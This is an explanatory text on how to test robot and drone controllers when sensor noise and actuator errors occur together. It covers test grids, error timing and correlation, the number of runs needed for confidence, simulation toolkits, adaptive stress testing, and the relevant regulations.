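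Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a robot completed a task 90% of the time regardless of the errors, 8% of the comparisons with two errors would still appear as emergent failures and 17% as compensated successes. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole test for the three models whose outputs are partly random, and the two rates changed by less than 3 percentage points. This does not rule out chance, which would also produce similar rates each time. A better control is to repeat each condition with new random draws and count how many outcomes change. OpenVLA-OFT was not one of the three models, so randomness in its output cannot explain its changes, but a slight difference in the simulated arm's motion might change the outcome of a borderline run.

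LIBERO-CTRL also cannot show how observation noise and actuation disturbance interact with each other, because its joint condition includes the other four perturbations. Adding a condition with only the corrupted images and the actuation errors would make this interaction measurable, but would require 400 more runs for each model at each severity.

### A grid of levels

Testing each error at only one strength is rarely enough, because the errors may not interact at mild levels yet interact strongly at high ones, as in the boat trial. A grid pairs each level of one error with each level of the other. The table shows such a grid for the hovering drone with gain k = 1.2, whose motors are too strong and whose sensor reads too high. The entries are position variances, with random errors as before (W = V = 1).

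| | Sensor correct | Sensor 20% high | Sensor 40% high | Sensor 60% high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors correct | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Motors 20% strong | 3.8 | 6.5 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Motors 40% strong | 7.1 | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Motors 60% strong | 30.5 | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

Testing one error at a time covers only the first row and the first column, where the drone is always stable. The drone is unstable in eight of the nine cells that combine both errors. A full test would also include motors that are too weak and sensors that read too low, because opposite faults can cancel each other out.

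### Timing and correlation

Two errors of fixed size can do different amounts of harm depending on when they occur. Suppose the hovering drone corrects half of its measured displacement at each step (k = 0.5). A gust pushes it 3 units east, and a sensor reading 4 units too far west sends it 2 units east. If both happen in the same step, the drone ends up 5 units from its mark. If the false reading comes three steps after the gust, the drone never strays more than 3 units, because it has corrected most of the first error by then.

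Random timing seldom tests the bad case, in which both errors occur at once. If each error is present in 1% of steps, independently of the other, both are present in 0.01% of steps. A run of 250 steps then has only about a 2.5% chance of containing any overlap, so testers have to schedule some.

The harm also depends on how often errors recur and when they start. Gu and colleagues found that falsifying a simulated four-legged robot's observations every 50 steps reduced its reward more than falsifying them every 100 steps. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that carry a memory from one camera image to the next. They altered the images for whole runs, for half of each run or at intervals, and found early or frequent errors especially harmful.

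Correlation matters even when errors occur at every step. Suppose the same drone has random errors in both observation and actuation (W = V = 1), and a failure means being more than 5 units east of its mark at a given moment.

| Relation between the two errors in each step | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Tend to cancel (correlation 0.5) | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Independent | 1 in 18,600 |
| Tend to push the same way (correlation −0.5) | 1 in 1,900 |

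The sensor and motors are equally accurate in all three rows. A test that draws their errors independently could therefore underestimate the failure rate about tenfold if a shared cause, such as a weak battery, pushes both errors in the same direction.

### How many runs?

Fifteen successes in 15 runs sound reassuring, but they are still compatible with a failure rate of about 18%. A robot that fails 18% of the time succeeds 15 times in a row with a probability of 0.82¹⁵, or about 5%. In general, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

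1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one fails. A grid with five levels of observation noise and five of actuation disturbance has 25 cells, so 299 runs in each come to 7,475. The 95% confidence then applies to each cell separately. Being 95% confident about all 25 together takes 619 runs without a failure in each, or 15,475 in total.

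Comparing two success rates also takes many runs. At the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 200 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 73% to 60%, like the one the delay seemed to cause on the boat. Pairing runs that start from the same position reduces this number if the same positions tend to fail in both conditions. If the two outcomes differ in only 27% of the pairs, about 120 pairs are enough.

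Detecting the interaction takes even more runs because its estimate combines the uncertainty of four success rates. Suppose these are 95% without errors, 80% and 75% with one error, and 47% with both. If the losses simply added, the success rate with both errors would be 60%, so the interaction is 13 percentage points. Detecting it with the same reliability takes about 300 unmatched runs in each condition, or 1,200 in all. Detecting an interaction half as large takes about four times as many.

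These figures assume the runs are independent. LIBERO-CTRL's 400 combinations cover 40 tasks with 10 variations each, and variations of one task tend to succeed or fail together. If outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.3, the 400 runs would carry about as much information as 108 independent ones. Sawada and Kasahara therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks. For OpenVLA-OFT's quarter-point difference, the 95% interval was −6 to +6.5 points, so even 2,800 runs at that severity did not rule out a moderate effect.

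Extra runs of one policy also don't measure how well the next policy trained by the same method would perform. Gu and colleagues trained three policies per method in their single-robot experiments. Even if all three of a method's policies passed a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of its policies that would fail is 63%. This uncertainty matters to a researcher who recommends a training method, but an engineer who will deploy one particular policy can ignore it.

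### What the available tools inject

Several collections of simulated tasks can add errors automatically, but some of them cover only one side of the loop.

| Tool | Errors in the observations | Errors in the actions | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OmniPiano | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIBERO-CTRL | Camera images | Yes | Only with four other perturbations |
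| ARB4WM | Camera images | No | No |
| RRLS | No | No | No |

Safe-control-gym, from Angela Schoellig's laboratory at the University of Toronto, simulates a cart-pole and several quadrotors. It can disturb observations and actions, apply external forces, and run conventional controllers for comparison. Glossop used it to apply one kind of disturbance at a time.

Robust-Gymnasium, the collection by Gu and colleagues, offers the widest choice. The 2025 paper describes more than 60 tasks, and Robust Gymnasium's *Overview*, its online documentation, now lists at least 170. Users can combine several errors and set when each one occurs. The published experiments nevertheless apply observation and action noise separately. In one of them, a PPO policy trained without noise ran as the two-legged HalfCheetah under random errors of two sizes:

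| Standard deviation of the noise | Reward, observation noise | Reward, action noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

Wibowo and colleagues point out that observation noise causes the greater loss at both levels, while action noise causes the greater further loss between them. A likely reason is that the smaller observation noise leaves little reward to lose. (The equal numbers are not equal errors, for the reasons given earlier.)

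These levels would also be too severe for a joint test. At 0.10, the separate losses of 4,850 and 1,961 add up to more than the undisturbed reward. Unless the joint reward fell far below zero, the interaction would be negative however the errors affected each other. A joint test needs errors mild enough that their combined separate losses leave most of the reward intact.

*OmniPiano* (2026) tests simulated robot hands on playing the piano. It separates the commanded action from the executed one and lets testers set the size, distribution and frequency of each error independently. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) instead varies physical properties of six simulated robots and their surroundings. A controller that scores well on *RRLS* tolerates those physical changes but may not tolerate observation noise or actuation disturbances.

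### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely reveal rare failures, so engineers also search for them. *Falsification* means looking for a simulated run that breaks a stated requirement, such as staying within 5 units of a mark. One version, *adaptive stress testing*, looks for the most probable run that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem as:

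maximise the probability of the run, subject to its last state being a failure

A search algorithm, often based on reinforcement learning, chooses the errors at each step. The simulator returns their probability and whether the robot has failed. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which errors lead to likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee and Mengshoel, 2018) used this method to find near-collisions in a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. The search needs no knowledge of how the system works inside, so it also suits neural networks.

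Later work applied the method to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing and to flight-planning software. For the flight-planning software, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that the method found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline search methods. A search can also introduce errors in different parts of the control loop. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which tests ship systems, lists both weather loads and sensor noise among the disturbances a search may choose.

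The hovering drone is simple enough to work out the answer by hand. Take k = 0.5 and independent random errors with a variance of 1 on both sides, and again count more than 5 units east as a failure. For normally distributed errors, the most probable run is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. It ends like this:

| Step | Disturbance | Sensor error | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
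| Third from last | 0.75 east | 0.38 west | 1.25 east |
| Second from last | 1.5 east | 0.75 west | 2.5 east |
| Last | 3 east | 1.5 west | 5 east |

The disturbance pushes the drone east while the sensor understates how far it has gone, so the drone corrects too little. With a perfect sensor, the last disturbance would have to be 3.75 units to cause a failure, and that run is about 6.5 times less probable than the one with both errors. The overall chance of failure at a given moment is 1 in 18,600 with both errors and 1 in 134,000 with the disturbance alone. With the noise alone, failure practically never happens. The failure found by a joint search is therefore about seven times as frequent as one would estimate from separate tests.

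The most probable failure also helps to measure the failure rate. Estimating a rate of 1 in 18,600 to within about 10% takes roughly 1.9 million ordinary random runs. For this drone, *importance sampling*, a form of rare-event sampling, gives the same accuracy with about 440 runs. It draws random errors centred on the run in the table, so that about half of the simulated runs fail. It weights each failure by its true probability divided by its probability under the altered draws. A run that follows the table exactly counts as 1/1,808 of a failure. The method can badly underestimate the rate if the robot also fails in a way that the altered draws rarely produce.

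An adversarial search looks for any failure within a perturbation budget, however unlikely. If each error may reach 2 units, an opponent can push this drone past 5 units in three steps by holding both errors at their limits. If each may reach only 1 unit, the drone can never go beyond 3 units. The search can find a dangerous combination that random sampling might miss in a million runs, but it doesn't measure how often that combination occurs. If it finds nothing, the robot may be robust or the search may be too weak.

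Random sampling gives an upper limit on the failure rate without requiring any knowledge of how the robot fails, but that limit depends on the distribution of errors the tester assumed. An adversarial search finds combinations of noise and disturbance that are dangerous however rarely they occur. A sensible plan is to run the search first, add the combinations it finds to the test grid, and then use service data to estimate how often they occur.

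### From the simulator to the working robot

Engineers can use *hardware-in-the-loop* testing as a step between simulation and a field trial. The robot's real computer runs its real software, while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and receives the motor commands. The tester can alter both at once without risking the robot. The test includes the computer's real delays, but the motors and the air are still simulated.

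Testers should add false position readings before the estimator, so that its checks can accept or reject them. They should add motor errors after the controller has recorded its command. If they change the recorded command too, the estimator predicts the motion that the motors will actually produce, and the test hides the mismatch between predicted and actual motion that made Doyle's counterexample fragile.

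Field runs are too expensive to cover a whole grid of conditions, so they should repeat a few cells from the simulated grid, including one that combines observation noise with actuation disturbance. On the boat, only the combined conditions showed how much the simulator overestimated the interaction between the two.

In service, the robot should log each command with the measured response, such as motor speed, and each sensor reading with its timestamp. These records show whether the errors are still within the tested range. Small changes can take many flights to detect: if the measured thrust varies by 5% from flight to flight, a lasting 3% loss takes about 22 flights to detect with 80% reliability. A slow sensor bias may not show up without a second sensor.

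A monitor also has to check the two errors together. In the grid above, the drone is unstable when both errors are at 40%, but separate alarms set at 50% would not go off.

A software update can invalidate earlier results, as the Amazon crashes illustrate. 299 successful runs of the old version are not evidence about the new one. Testers can run both versions with the same starting positions and random errors, then examine every run whose outcome changed. Lee and Mengshoel offer a more targeted method, *differential* stress testing, which searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. The joint cells need repeating even if the update affects only one side of the loop, because a change in gain alters how much error the other side can tolerate.

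### What the rules require

Current rules either require robustness in general terms or divide the problem into parts. None of the four considered here requires a test run with both observation noise and actuation disturbance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible means, but does not specify which error sizes or combinations to test, or how many runs to make. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks, and the European Commission is to encourage their development. The article does not apply directly to drones covered by EU aviation law, but regulators must take its requirements into account when they write rules for those aircraft.

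Two standards for road vehicles divide the problem by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed steering motor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene in low sun. A car with a weak steering motor and a camera dazzled by the sun falls under both. ISO 26262 addresses some combinations of faults, such as a broken sensor whose monitor has also failed, and ISO 21448 includes a search for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour. A manufacturer could include joint tests under either standard, but neither sets out the four-condition comparison needed to measure an interaction.

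Flight-control specifications set more exact requirements for stability, commonly that a loop tolerate half to double its gain, or a phase shift of 45 degrees. But the military specification that Lehtomaki and colleagues criticised varied only one channel at a time. A multi-loop disk margin would cover much of what that approach misses, though a manufacturer would still need joint test runs for the errors it leaves out.
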